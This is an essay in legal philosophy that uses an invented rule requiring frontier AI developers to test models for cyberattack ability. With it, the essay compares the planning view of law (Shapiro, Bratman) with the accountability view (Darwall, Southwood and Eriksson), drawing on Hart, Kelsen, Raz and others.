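# Coordination and accountability as functions of safety rules for AI developers

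## What does it mean to ask what a legal rule is for?

Safety rules for AI developers are legal requirements on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted such rules. A simple invented example, called the testing rule here, requires a developer to test each new frontier model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks and forbids releasing the model until specified safeguards are in place.

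There are two different reasons to want the testing rule. The first is that every developer will then follow the same known procedure. Without the rule, one company might test during training and another a week after release, using methods nobody can compare, and a hospital deciding how quickly to patch its systems would not know what to expect from either. The second is that someone will then be able to demand the tests and hold developers accountable for skipping them.

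Philosophers have built general theories around each of these thoughts. On the planning view, which the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro has developed, legal rules mainly work as shared plans that coordinate conduct by settling what people are to do. On the accountability view, which owes much to the moral philosopher Stephen Darwall, rules mainly give someone the standing to demand certain conduct and to hold people accountable when they fail to comply.

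Coordination and accountability are often reasons for the same statute, but in unusual conditions one can support a rule when the other does not. Suppose every developer already runs the same tests at the same stage because each finds it useful. A rule requiring the tests would do little for coordination, but it would entitle people to complain if a developer stopped. If most developers instead ignored the rule for years, it would have failed to coordinate them but might still give people valid grounds for complaint.

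### Coordination and accountability

A coordination problem is a situation in which each party wants to act in step with the others and more than one way of doing so is available. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, give the examples of two friends who want to meet for a drink after work, a string quartet that needs a common tempo and key, and drivers who all need to keep to the same side of the road. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1969 that conventions are solutions to problems of this sort when they keep coming up. On his definition, a regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention if the following is true in almost every instance, and is common knowledge in the group (everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on):

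1. almost everyone follows the regularity;
2. almost everyone expects almost everyone else to follow it;
3. almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. given that almost everyone follows it, almost everyone prefers that any one more person follow it too;
5. there is some other regularity, incompatible with this one, that almost everyone would want each person to follow if almost everyone were following that one instead.

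The fourth condition is roughly that nobody wants to be the exception, and the fifth is that the group could have settled on something else. Driving on the left, for example, meets both conditions.

Part of what the testing rule settles, namely which tests to run, looks like a coordination problem. If there are two decent sets of cyberattack tests, and the results are much more useful when outsiders can compare them, each developer has a reason to run whichever set the others run. But a developer that would skip the tests to gain a month's lead while its rivals ran them does not satisfy the fourth condition, and if many developers are like that, the choice of whether to test at all is not a coordination problem in Lewis's sense. Southwood and Eriksson loosen his definition in several places. They do not require near-universal conformity, and they allow the parties to disagree about which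 solution is best. But they still require that people generally want to conform if the others do.

Their own thesis is that conventions are distinct from norms, by which they mean rules that a group accepts, and that the two have different functions. They imagine friends who have lunch every Friday at noon at Imelda's Inn. Each wants to be where the others are, and another inn would have done as well. These friends loathe obligations and would no longer enjoy lunch if anyone felt required to come. They have a convention but no norm, so nobody has grounds for complaint when one of them stays away. The paper also imagines the reverse case, a country with a norm but without the matching behaviour. People there generally accept that one must not urinate in public swimming pools and disapprove of anyone they catch, but very often do it themselves.

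Southwood and Eriksson conclude that conventions serve to coordinate, while the core function of norms is to make people accountable to one another. Norms "create a generally recognised right or entitlement to demand and expect things" of other people. They explain that people would want this because others' actions often harm us and we cannot count on others to consider our interests, so each of us gives up some authority over our own conduct on condition that the others do the same.

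Lawyers and philosophers use the term "standing" for a recognised entitlement to make a demand or complaint that the other party must answer. The right to sue in court is one legal form of standing. A regulator that can require a written explanation from a developer also has standing, even if it can do nothing further with the answer.

Imelda's Inn and the Moldovan pools are thought experiments about social norms. A statute differs from a social norm in that a legislature writes it and officials enforce it. The examples show that coordination and accountability can each exist without the other, but they do not show which matters more in law.

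### Rules for the public and rules for officials

Legal theorists have also long distinguished rules by audience. Conduct rules tell people how to act, while decision rules tell officials how to respond to what people did. Jeremy Bentham gave the example of theft, where one law, "Let no man steal", is addressed to everybody, and a separate law orders the judge to have convicted thieves hanged. The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen revived the distinction in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984) with a thought experiment that puts the general public in one soundproof room and officials in another. A lawmaker would have to send each room its own messages, and we can classify a real rule by asking which room would need to hear it. A great many rules would need to be heard in both. A criminal statute, for example, warns the public off certain behaviour and, in the same words, instructs judges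 what to do with those who engage in it.

In practice, officials and the public learn of the rules addressed to each other, so decision rules, which guide officials, have side effects on conduct. For example, if a regulator sent its staff a memo telling them to excuse every developer's first breach of the testing rule, that might be a fair way to treat honest mistakes in a new field. But once developers heard about it, they would have less reason to follow the rule.

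Dan-Cohen also points out that saying judges "apply" the law against theft obscures a second norm. The law against theft forbids stealing, but a judge passing sentence is not deciding whether to steal. The judge follows a separate norm, which applies when there is a rule against stealing and the defendant broke it. Once the two norms are distinguished, whether officials should enforce a conduct rule every time someone breaks it becomes a question of policy. The philosopher R. A. Duff, in *Rule-Violations and Wrongdoings*, finds a similar division within morality, where some considerations guide action and others, such as excuses, guide only our judgement of it afterwards.

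Dan-Cohen thought the distinction was generally valid but limited his claims to criminal law. *Counter-Revolution in Constitutional Criminal Procedure*, a later article in the Michigan Law Review, adapts it to another field. Extending it to company regulation seems a small step, since a safety statute also has to guide both companies and the officials who deal with them.

The planning view and the accountability view each apply to both conduct rules and decision rules. Somebody who demands that a developer run its tests is holding it to a conduct rule. A regulator's staff can use a published schedule of penalties, which is a decision rule, as a plan for their work.

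### Kelsen and Hart

Bentham believed that a decision rule always implies a conduct rule. If the law orders judges to hang thieves, the public will understand that it must not steal. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen went much further in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945). Law, morality and religion all forbid murder, he argued, but law does so by providing that if one man commits murder, another man, designated by the legal order, shall apply a measure of coercion against him. To say that an act is legally forbidden, on this view, just means that it is the condition for such a sanction. The norm "one shall not steal" is therefore superfluous in an exact statement of the law, because the norm that attaches the punishment already contains it. Kelsen called the latter, in a phrase Dan-Cohen quotes, "the only genuine legal norm".

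In this form, the testing rule is roughly an instruction to courts to order a certain penalty if a developer releases a frontier model without the tests and safeguards. Developers appear only in the condition, and the rule no longer instructs them.

Kelsen did not think that law works only through fear. He treated coercion as part of what a rule provides for, whatever anyone's state of mind, so the rule against theft stays valid even when the thief gets away. He also wrote, in the same book, that this rule is valid for the people who have to obey it as well as for the judge. According to *Hans Kelsen as Outliner* (Paulson, 2021), Kelsen revised the theory in the 1930s, making the empowering of officials basic and obligation derivative. On that version, the testing rule gives a court the power to impose a penalty, and whether the court must use it is a separate question. According to *Efficacy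 as a Condition of Validity in Kelsen's General Theory of Norms* (Burazin, 2021), Kelsen's last book still treats judges and agencies as the immediate addressees of general legal norms and leaves the norms of ordinary behaviour implicit.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *The Variety of Laws*, he calls the theory "formidable and interesting" but objects that it gets its uniformity by distorting what different rules do. He argues that criminal law characteristically sets standards of behaviour and leaves people to discover them, recognise that they are covered, and conform without an official's help. Courts and prosecutions are vital for dealing with failures of this process, but in his view law mainly works through the ways people use it "to control, to guide, and to plan life out of court".

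Hart supports this by comparing a fine with a tax. Both may direct officials to take the same sum from the same person, but a fine is imposed for a breach of duty, which is hard to express in a theory that starts from the direction to officials. Hart admits that the line can blur. When inflation makes a fine so small that people pay it cheerfully, they come to see it as a mere tax, and offences become frequent. A developer that budgets for the penalty and ships an untested model would likewise be treating the testing rule as a tax rather than a duty.

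Defenders of Kelsen's approach sometimes say that it makes clear everything a "bad man" would want to know about the law. Hart asks why the law should not be equally for the puzzled man, who is willing to do what it requires if someone tells him what that is. He compares Kelsen's approach to restating all the rules of cricket as instructions to the umpire and the scorer, which would obscure how the players use the rules to play.

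Dan-Cohen records a possible answer to Hart in a footnote. Alf Ross, a legal philosopher who shared Kelsen's position, granted that citizens experience the rules addressed to them as separate from the rules for officials, but he considered this a fact about psychology. Logically, he held, there was only one set of rules, because the rules for officials already implied everything in the rules for citizens. The memo about first breaches suggests why this is hard to accept. Someone who knew only how officials were to react would conclude that each developer may release one untested model, which the lawmaker never meant to permit. Where officials may forgive, excuse or ignore some breaches, one cannot infer the conduct rule from the decision rules, and Hart seems right to insist on keeping it in view.

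The planning view starts from Hart's reply that rules serve their purpose mostly before anything has gone wrong. Kelsen and the accountability view are both concerned with what happens after a breach, but for Kelsen, a rule directs or empowers an official to use force. This doesn't require the developer to owe anyone the tests or an explanation, so Kelsen is not an early proponent of the accountability view.

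### What it is to accept a rule

Hart's distinction between a rule and a habit is his most important idea for both later views. In his book's opening chapter, *Persistent Questions*, he notes that everyone in a group may go to the cinema every week without any rule that they must, but that in the England he was describing there was a rule that a man must bare his head in church. According to the chapter *Sovereign and Subject*, where there is a rule, people criticise those who depart from it, themselves included, and press those who seem about to. They regard the actual or threatened departure as a good reason for this response, and the person on the receiving end usually agrees. At least some of them also see the behaviour as a standard for the whole group. Hart calls this a "critical reflective attitude". People show it through such criticism and pressure, and it need not involve any feeling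 of compulsion.

Hart had the same reason for rejecting the theory that to have an obligation is simply to be likely to suffer for disobedience. A man who has bribed the court still has his obligation, though he will not be punished. Hart writes in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* that a breach is a reason for a hostile reaction, as well as a sign that one is coming. But any society is likely to include people who reject its rules and watch them only as signs of possible punishment, and he thought a good theory had to account for them as well as for the majority who accept the rules.

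If all frontier developers happened to run cyberattack tests before release, that alone would be a shared habit. It would become a rule among them once they treated an untested release as a lapse and told the company responsible, and that company accepted that they were entitled to say so. Someone who thinks rules are for planning will notice the common standard in this description, while someone who thinks they are for accountability will notice the demands and the admission that they are legitimate. Southwood and Eriksson take their account of what it is to accept a norm from this part of Hart's work.

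Hart says less about who is entitled to make the demands. In the same chapter on primary and secondary rules, he observes that the word "obligation" contains the image of a bond, like a chain with someone holding the other end. In criminal law the group or its officials hold it, while in civil law the group hands it to a private individual, who may choose whether to insist on performance. A lawmaker drafting the testing rule also has to choose who can enforce it, perhaps a state attorney general or the hospital whose systems an untested model helped to attack.

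### Three things "mainly for" can mean

The claim that rules are "mainly for" something is ambiguous, and some of the apparent disagreement comes from this. It can be a claim about what makes something a rule, as in Hart's contrast between the cinema and the church. It can also be a claim about what caused rules to appear and keeps them going, or about the good they do that justifies having them.

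The answers need not agree. Perhaps the testing rule is a rule because people treat it as a standard and criticise departures from it, was passed because of a frightening incident in an election year, and is justified, if at all, by a reduction in successful cyberattacks. Southwood and Eriksson compare norms to knives, which one cannot understand without mentioning cutting. But they decline to infer from the function of norms how norms arose, calling that "dangerous territory", and they stress that a norm can create accountability and still be unjust or stupid, much as a knife can cut bread or kill someone.

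Philosophers in this debate mostly argue about the first question, while lawmakers mostly need an answer to the third. Even if nothing counts as a rule unless somebody has standing to complain of a breach, it doesn't follow that a safety statute should let private citizens sue, because an official's standing might be enough, or might work better. Similarly, even if all law consists of plans, the best plan for frontier AI could still include rights to complain. To get from a theory of what rules are to advice about what to enact, we also need premises about how developers behave and what enforcement costs.

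A further difficulty is that the two views developed in different literatures, and their defenders seldom engage each other directly. The planning view belongs to general jurisprudence. Shapiro motivated it by criticising Hart, and Kramer's reply, *In Defense of Hart*, defends Hart but barely discusses the planning theory itself. The accountability view comes from moral philosophy and the study of social norms. When Southwood and Eriksson argue that norms are not for coordinating, they are arguing against people who think of norms as conventions in Lewis's sense, and a plan that a legislature adopts is not obviously a convention of that kind. None of these writers discusses AI companies in the works described here, so applying their views to frontier developers is largely an inference from what they wrote about theft, chess, cricket and Friday lunches.

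## How does the planning view explain what rules do?

The planning view starts from a theory about individuals, which the philosopher Michael Bratman set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Celano (2012) explains in *Law, Plans and Practical Rationality* that Bratman begins with the limits of human thinking. Nobody can weigh every option afresh at each moment, and someone who tried would be hard to work with because others could not predict their actions. People make plans to get around both difficulties.

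Suppose someone plans to go to a bookshop tomorrow. She has settled whether to go and stops deliberating about it, but her plan is still partial because she has not decided when to leave or whether to take the bus. Bratman holds that having the plan puts her under two rational demands. She has to find a means of carrying it out (he calls this means-end coherence), and her plans have to be consistent with one another and with what she believes. These demands narrow her later thinking. The bus timetable becomes relevant, and she no longer considers an all-day trip to another city. Bratman calls plans "framework reasons" because they shape what she deliberates about, whereas an ordinary reason, such as wanting a new novel, counts for or against going.

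She may still change her mind if she hears that the shop has burned down. But if she reconsidered the plan every hour, it wouldn't save her any thought, and her friends couldn't use it to know where to find her.

### From a shared dinner to a legal system

In *Legality* (2011), Shapiro argues that legal systems are highly complex tools for creating and applying plans. He builds up to this claim with a story about cooking, which Farrell retells in *On the Value of Jurisprudence*. One person plans to cook dinner. Then two friends cook together and have to divide the tasks. They start a cooking club, which adopts general policies and lets certain members decide some matters for the rest. The club turns into a catering company, with employees who follow orders.

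Planning for someone else is the step that matters most for law. Shapiro says that when the head chef gives an order, she adopts a plan for the sous chef. Because the sous chef accepts that she may plan for him, he treats the order as though he had made the plan himself. Ignoring it would go against his own decision to defer to her. Their hierarchy is therefore also a plan about who makes the other plans.

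The founders then sell their shares and move to an uninhabited island in the South Pacific. At first they hunt and gather in small groups and need no plan for the island as a whole. Winter brings a food shortage, so they take up farming and create private property to stop people living off the work of others. They begin to trade, and disputes arise even among islanders who are willing to do what is right but cannot agree on what that is. Eventually the group grows too large to decide things by consensus. The islanders adopt a "master plan" that authorises some people to make plans for everyone and others to apply those plans, and they turn these roles into lasting offices. Shapiro thinks the island now has a legal system, with the master plan as its constitution.

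Nobody on the island punishes disobedience, because the islanders all accept the plans. Shapiro concludes, contrary to Kelsen, that sanctions are not essential to law. He also uses the story to address a puzzle about where legal power comes from. A legislature gets its power from a legal rule, but someone with legal power must have made that rule, and their power must have come from an earlier rule, and so on. Shapiro answers that people can make plans, including plans about who will plan, without any law permitting them to.

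Without the story, his conditions for the existence of a legal system are these:

1. a master plan sets up a public, impersonal and hierarchical activity of planning for a community;
2. most of the officials it designates accept it;
3. the community normally abides by the plans they make under it.

The master plan may be wicked, and the people who live under it may hate it.

### Which problems call for law?

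Small groups can often manage by improvising or talking things over. Shapiro thinks a community needs law when it faces many serious moral problems whose solutions are complex, contentious or arbitrary. He calls these conditions the "circumstances of legality".

The testing rule deals with all these kinds of problems. The choice between two equally good sets of cyberattack tests is arbitrary. How much risk hospitals should bear for the sake of a useful new model is contentious. Working out which safeguards would stop an attacker is complex, and few people have the knowledge to do it. In each case the parties could deliberate or bargain for a long time, and a planner they accept can settle the matter.

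The planning view covers much more than Lewis's theory of convention does, because it includes problems that are not clearly coordination problems in his sense. Celano's list of what legal planning can settle includes moral disputes and "battles of the sexes", in which both parties want to act together but each prefers a different way of doing it. A legislature can also plan for developers that would rather skip safety tests.

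This breadth makes the planning view more plausible as an account of real statutes, but it also blurs the contrast with the accountability view. Shapiro himself says that legal planning can "provide methods of accountability", and he treats this as one of several benefits of a good plan, alongside easier deliberation and more predictable behaviour.

He also makes the stronger claim that law, by its nature, aims to remedy the moral problems found in the circumstances of legality. Farrell objects that we can imagine legal systems without this aim. The objection matters to a theory of what all law must be, but someone drafting the testing rule needs only the more modest claim that frontier AI presents the kind of problems that planning can help with.

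### People who do not share the goal

According to Shapiro, employees of the catering company who may care nothing about cooking can still carry out a plan with people who do. Farrell gives the example of someone paid to do another person's shopping. The shopper accepts the plan by buying what is on the list and leaving the cooking to whoever has that job, and doesn't need to care whether dinner gets made.

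*Whom Should You Trust?* (Crocker 2011) applies the point to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbade businesses such as Ollie's Barbecue in Birmingham, Alabama, from turning customers away because of their race. Merchants and officials who kept their racist beliefs still had to conform. Shapiro calls participants who do not share a plan's goals "alienated". He advises designers to surround them with so many plans, and so many people who apply and enforce those plans, that they act as committed participants would. Sanctions can have a role here, in keeping alienated people to the plan. A developer that considers cyberattack tests a waste of time may run them anyway if it cannot otherwise release its model.

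Ekow Yankah, reviewing the book for the law review website Jotwell, points out that for many people law is a set of plans that others impose on them. Shapiro can agree, since under his conditions most officials must accept the master plan, while everyone else need only generally comply. But this makes it less clear in what sense the law is those people's plan at all, a difficulty Celano presses.

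### Trust and discretion

Planners who cannot count on shared goals have to decide how much to leave to each participant. They will give wide discretion to people they consider competent and well-meaning, and detailed instructions to everyone else. Shapiro calls the resulting distribution an "economy of trust". In Crocker's example, Congress could write detailed clean air rules itself or set broad goals and leave the rest to an agency. Leaving the details to the agency suggests that Congress trusts the agency's expertise, which gives courts a reason to defer to it.

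A legislature that trusted developers on every point might have the testing rule require only "appropriate" cyberattack tests, while one that distrusted them would list the tests, the passing score and the deadline. Legislators might also trust developers' competence but not their character. If they thought developers were the best judges of which tests to run but too eager to release their models, they could let developers choose the tests but fix the passing score themselves.

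Shapiro wants interpreters to respect these decisions. Before choosing a method for reading a statute, a judge should:

1. ask how much competence and good character each method requires of the people who use it;
2. find out how far the system's planners trusted the relevant people on both counts;
3. choose the method that best furthers the objectives those people were given, assuming they are as trustworthy as the planners thought.

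If a developer replaces a listed test with its own and argues that this serves the rule's purpose better, a judge who accepts the argument gives the developer discretion that the legislature had withheld. Reading a deliberately open rule as a checklist would be the opposite mistake. Shapiro has the same complaint about Ronald Dworkin, who thought that judges should read the law in its morally best light. Shapiro thinks this asks judges to reopen questions that the law was supposed to have settled, and ignores how much the system's designers trusted judges to reopen them.

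Crocker finds the idea of an economy of trust illuminating but thinks it is really about distrust. He also doubts that judges can reliably discover the planners' attitudes. For example, the Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution bars citizens of one state from suing another state in federal court, and the Supreme Court later extended the bar to suits by a state's own citizens. The judges may have been overriding the planners or giving effect to the planners' distrust of federal courts. Shapiro says the planners who count are those whose work nobody has since modified or replaced, but we can know who they are without knowing what they thought about a case they never mentioned.

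Crocker worries more about rigidity. Trust changes with experience, so he would rather treat plans as rough guides that people can revise as they go. This seems only partly right for the testing rule. If legislators wrote detailed instructions because they distrusted developers, letting developers revise those instructions would defeat the purpose. But regulators will learn things about each company that the legislature did not know. The planning view can accommodate this if legislators also specify in the statute who may loosen or tighten the instructions, and on what evidence.

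### Finnis, Raz and Green on authority

Other legal philosophers had connected law with coordination well before Shapiro. John Finnis, a natural law theorist, argued in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) that a group can choose among ways of coordinating for the common good only by unanimity or by authority, and that large communities can rarely reach unanimity. He added that intelligent and dedicated people may need more authority than others, because they think of more worthwhile things to do together. Shapiro's island is a similar case, since people of good will there cannot agree. *The Planning Theory and Natural Law* (2015) finds other resemblances between Shapiro's view and natural law theory, above all his claim that law has a moral aim, although Shapiro rejects natural law theory.

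In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that the normal way to establish that someone has legitimate authority over you is to show that you would better follow the reasons you already have by accepting their directives than by judging for yourself. A regulator can meet this standard by coordinating developers. If it is well placed to get everyone to run the same tests, a developer that wants comparable results does better by following its choice. But a regulator's authority can vary by developer and subject. It might have authority over which common tests to run and none over how to secure a model that the developer's own engineers understand much better.

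Leslie Green doubted that coordination requires authority. He argued in the 1980s that people in a true coordination problem already want to do what the others do, so they only need to know what that will be. They can learn this from an announcement that no one treats as binding. People who would rather defect do have to be bound, but then the problem is no longer strictly one of coordination. For the testing rule, this suggests that a respected trade association could choose the common tests. But if several bodies each publish their own set, developers need to know whose choice counts, and an accepted authority can settle that too. Green's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that coordination requires law than against the claim that law can help with it.

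### Whose plan is it, and does it give anyone a reason?

In Bratman's theory, plans commit the people who make them. Celano asks why a plan that someone else makes for me should commit me to anything. If a stranger "plans" that I will mow his lawn, I can reply "so what?" A sous chef cannot say this to the head chef, but only because he has accepted the head chef's right to plan for him.

Celano thinks Shapiro could reply in two ways. He could say that laws are plans only for officials, who all occupy roles in the planning institution, or only for those who accept them, whether officials or members of the public. Celano finds passages in *Legality* that support each reply. Either way, Shapiro would have to give up the bold claim that laws are plans for everyone they apply to. The second reply also seems almost trivial to Celano, because it says only that people who commit themselves are committed.

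A defender's best course is probably to admit the limitation and argue that it is minor. Shapiro's conditions for a legal system do not require the public to accept the master plan, and officials can make and carry out a plan for how developers will behave whether or not developers agree to it. But the theory then describes reluctant developers less well than willing ones. A developer that accepts the regulator's authority will treat the question of testing as settled and start booking laboratory time, while one that rejects it will treat the rule as a fact about what officials are likely to do. Without a fuller account of the second developer, the planning view comes close to Kelsen's, in which rules are addressed to officials.

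Celano also doubts that a plan gives even its maker a reason to carry it out. Suppose an executive plans to release a dangerous model for no good reason. If having a plan were itself a reason to carry it out, she could make the release more rational just by planning it. Bratman calls this unacceptable "bootstrapping". On his view, a plan guides which options she should consider but adds no weight to the case for the release. Plans therefore differ from mandatory rules as Raz understands them, which are both reasons to act and reasons to disregard some opposing considerations. Celano concludes that calling laws plans does not explain how law could give people reasons to do what it requires, which many legal philosophers expect a theory of law to explain.

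Shapiro can reply that he does not need law to do this. Farrell explains that Shapiro takes "the developer has a legal obligation to test" to mean that, from the legal point of view, the developer ought to test. Someone who rejects the law can say this truthfully, just as an atheist can say what a religion requires. Consistency also requires people who have accepted the master plan to follow its directives, because ignoring them would contradict their own decision to defer.

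Farrell points out that a follower of Hart could interpret legal obligation in the same way, so this interpretation does not favour plans over rules. He also wonders what would stop us from speaking of "gunman-obligations", meaning what a victim ought to do from the gunman's point of view. Shapiro could answer that law has a moral aim and gunmen do not, but Farrell disputes that claim. The reply does meet Celano's objection, but it means that the planning view gives a developer little reason to comply. That reason would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the benefits of the rule or the penalty for breaking it.

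Exceptions raise a related problem. Shapiro holds that laws, unlike everyday plans, specify when people may set them aside, but Celano considers it unreasonable to expect lawmakers to list every such case in advance. Imagine that attackers have shut down a hospital network and an untested model could repair it within the hour. If the testing rule has no exception for this, strict compliance looks foolish, but an exception for "compelling reasons" would send everyone back to deliberating. Celano allows that exceptionless rules can be sensible in particular settings, such as traffic lights, and that strict rules can be a good way to allocate the power to decide. Shapiro's economy of trust suggests using such a rule for developers when legislators think that companies would invent emergencies more often than they would face real ones.

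### Do social facts alone fix what the law requires?

Shapiro is a legal positivist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* describes positivists as holding that the grounds of law are exclusively a matter of social or non-moral facts. Shapiro argues for positivism by claiming that laws are plans and that social facts about a plan's adoption and acceptance fix its content, so social facts must also fix the content of the law.

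Hershovitz (2013), in *The Model of Plans and the Prospects for Positivism*, accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows. The argument needs a further step, from the plan's content to what the law requires. Promises show why someone might doubt that step. If I tell a child that I will take her to the zoo, it is a social fact that I said so, but what I owe her depends on both that fact and the moral principle that people should keep their promises. A reviewer for Jotwell uses this example to explain Dworkin's late view that legal obligations arise from legal practices in a similar way. On such a view, everyone could agree that the legislature adopted the testing rule as a plan and still need moral argument to work out what developers must do as a result.

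Mark Greenberg, in another review for Jotwell, attacks the second premise as it applies to law. The content of a terrorist's plan to blow up a bridge is plausibly whatever he intends, but a legal system's plan is not in any one person's head. Interpreters have to construct it from statutes, decisions and practices, and Greenberg thinks they cannot do so without relying on values. Shapiro agrees but says the relevant values are those of the legal system itself. Greenberg answers that interpreters would then have to decide whose words and actions count towards the system's values, and how much, and he thinks the answer depends partly on fairness and democracy. Suppose a regulator tells developers that one round of tests is enough, and they rely on this for two years. Whether the regulator's statement now affects what the testing rule requires seems to depend partly on whether ignoring it would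 be unfair.

Shapiro's best reply draws on what he calls the logic of planning. To know whether I have a plan to spend the winter holiday in Mexico, I should not have to work out whether going is a good idea, since the plan was supposed to settle that. Likewise, a law would not settle a moral question if people had to answer that question to know what the law was. He concludes that moral facts can never help to determine what the law is, a position known as exclusive legal positivism.

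Celano, following Jeremy Waldron, objects that a plan can settle one moral question and leave another open, as a rule might forbid unfair treatment without defining it. He adds that Shapiro shows at most that law has to resist constant re-evaluation to be useful. That could make it desirable to have laws whose content people can find out from uncontroversial facts, but it does not seem to show that all laws are like this.

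The weaker conclusion is enough for most drafting. Even if Hershovitz and Greenberg are right about the nature of law, a legislature that wants every developer to run the same tests has good reason to describe them in terms engineers can follow without first agreeing about ethics.

### Are institutions doing the work?

Many groups make plans without making law, so Shapiro needs a way to distinguish legal planning from other kinds. He proposes that a legal system is "self-certifying", meaning that it may enforce its rules without first showing a superior authority that they are valid. In his example, police in Florida can pull a naked swimmer out of a pool on their own authority, but a condominium board that has banned naked swimming has to call the police. Ehrenberg, in *Law as Plan and Artifact*, replies that the same board could cut the power to the television room at 11 p.m. without asking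 anyone, while a town in financial trouble may need a state board's approval for its spending. He thinks self-certification is too common outside law, and too uneven within it, to distinguish legal planning.

Ehrenberg also objects that laws outlast plans. If friends lose interest in a camping trip, their plan lapses, but a statute that nobody wants usually stays in force until an official repeals it or declares it invalid. He imagines an old law so absurd that any official who noticed it would strike it down. Until one does, the law still belongs to the legal system, unlike a foreign law. To explain this, he turns to the philosopher John Searle, who holds that people create institutions by giving things a status under rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". The status carries rights and duties that others come to rely on. For example, two parties may no longer need a contract, but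 each knows that the other could enforce it until they dissolve it.

Shapiro answered some of this at a workshop in Antwerp in 2012. If a nuclear bomb killed everyone in Belgium, he said, nobody would need to dismantle its legal system. He also noted that Americans replaced their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, by a procedure the Articles did not allow. Ehrenberg accepts that institutions depend on people and their beliefs, but maintains that ending a legal system generally takes some official act that people come to accept, even if the old system did not provide for it.

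Ehrenberg still regards law as a plan, but argues that its institutional character lets it survive after people have stopped finding it useful. Shapiro can also account for much of this endurance, because a master plan can direct officials to treat earlier laws as valid until someone repeals them. Under Searle's formula, a vote of the legislature counts as enacting the testing rule, but the planning view is still needed to explain why anyone would want such a rule. Ehrenberg's point remains a practical warning for whoever drafts it. Engineers who discover that a test no longer detects anything can drop it from their own plans right away, but if the statute names the test, developers will have to keep running it until someone with the power to change the law does so.

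## How does the accountability view explain what rules do?

The planning view offers little to a developer that rejects the regulator's authority, beyond the fact that officials have made a plan for it. The accountability view starts with the people who can object when such a developer breaks a rule. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall (2007) applies to law a theory he had developed for morality in a 2006 book. The theory rests on a distinction between two ways of giving someone a reason to act.

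### The trodden foot

Suppose someone is standing on your foot, and you want to give him a reason to move. You could get him to see that you are in pain. If he sympathises, he will regard your pain as bad and see a reason to end it. This reason applies to anyone who could end the pain, and to him because he is well placed to do so. You need not speak, since a grimace or a whimper might be enough, and he need not take your word for anything.

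You could instead demand that he get off, as the person whose foot it is, as a member of a moral community that holds people to keeping off each other's feet, or as both. Your demand gives him a reason that concerns his relation to you. He can accept this reason only if he accepts that you have the authority to make the demand, and therefore that you will have grounds for complaint if he stays where he is. Darwall calls such a reason second-personal. It exists only because someone has the authority to demand the act, and it makes the other person answerable for doing it.

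A hospital might likewise show a developer how many operations the hospital would have to cancel after a cyberattack. That gives anyone who could help prevent the attack a reason to act, including a security firm or a rival company. If a regulator with authority over the developer demands the tests, the developer has a further reason to run them and owes the regulator an answer if it does not.

Darwall then imagines a man who takes great care never to step on anyone's foot. If an action would involve doing so, he treats that as the weightiest possible reason against it, perhaps even as a reason to ignore everything in its favour. But he denies that anyone, including God, has the authority to demand this of him. His position is consistent, but he cannot hold it and also believe that other people have a right to his keeping off their feet. In Darwall's view, he cannot believe that he has a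 moral obligation to keep off them either, because the idea of a moral obligation includes being responsible to someone for meeting it.

Logic is similar. Reason requires us not to contradict what follows from what we know, but a stranger has no standing to demand that we think logically. People can gain that standing, for example by setting out to solve a problem together.

A developer could act like the careful man. It might test every model more thoroughly than the testing rule requires, publish the results so that others could plan around them, and tell anyone who asked about its methods that they were its own business. It would then be doing nearly everything that coordination calls for. But nobody could require it to explain itself, and nobody would have grounds for complaint if it dropped the tests next year.

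### Four concepts that come together

Darwall defines four concepts in terms of one another. For any two people, A and B:

1. A has practical authority over B if, and only if, B has a second-personal reason to comply with A's valid demands and is responsible to A for doing so.
2. B is responsible to A if, and only if, A has the authority to make some valid demand of B, which thereby gives B a second-personal reason to comply.
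3. A valid demand is one that A has the practical authority to make of B, and that thereby gives B a second-personal reason to comply and some responsibility to A for complying.
4. A second-personal reason is one that consists in, or derives from, a valid demand by someone with practical authority over B, and B is accountable for complying with that demand.

The four ideas are defined in terms of one another, so the definitions would not help somebody who had none of them. They do show that anyone who accepts one of the ideas is committed to the rest. Darwall concludes that premises which leave out all four can never entail a conclusion that contains one. For example, we can tell the man who avoids feet how much pain a heavy boot causes, how much better the world would be without that pain, and how strong his reasons are for stepping carefully. He can agree with all of this and still deny,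 without contradicting himself, that anyone may demand that he step carefully. To show that someone may, we would need a further premise about who has authority over whom.

Arguments for safety rules can have the same gap. Proof that cyberattack tests would prevent a great deal of harm would show that developers have good reason to run them, but not that any particular body may demand the results.

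Darwall uses this point against consequentialists, who judge actions or rules by their results, but he does not think it refutes them. In the 3:AM interview *From the Second Person*, he says that someone could accept his analysis of the concepts and still argue for a version of rule utilitarianism, provided it was grounded in people's equal authority to make demands. He rejects the attempt to derive that authority from good results alone.

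Indirect consequentialists, who judge practices, rather than single acts, by their results, can reply that we are right to set up a practice of holding one another responsible because it does so much good. On their view, the practice then gives its members the authority to make demands. If Darwall objects that good results do not give us a right to set up such a practice, he may be confusing having a right to set it up with being right to set it up, which is what the consequentialist claims.

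In a later essay, *Bipolar Obligation* (2013), Darwall argues that under rule consequentialism a promiser would not ultimately owe anything to the person who receives her promise. A rule consequentialist can favour a practice of promising in which that person may insist on the promise or release her from it. But her only real moral obligation would be to follow a useful rule.

Legislators mostly don't need to resolve this dispute. If they give hospitals a right to sue only because lawsuits would make developers more careful, hospitals will still have legal standing. A more modest version of Darwall's point remains true, since the usefulness of lawsuits would not give hospitals standing unless someone with authority had enacted the right.

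### Does a demand create the duty?

*Rights and the second-person standpoint* identifies a dilemma in Darwall's theory. Darwall holds that a demand gives people a reason they would not otherwise have had, and that all moral obligation is second-personal in this way. If both claims are true, it is hard to see how the man could have had an obligation to keep off your foot before you said anything. But if he already had one, your demand seems only to have drawn his attention to it, much as the grimace might have done.

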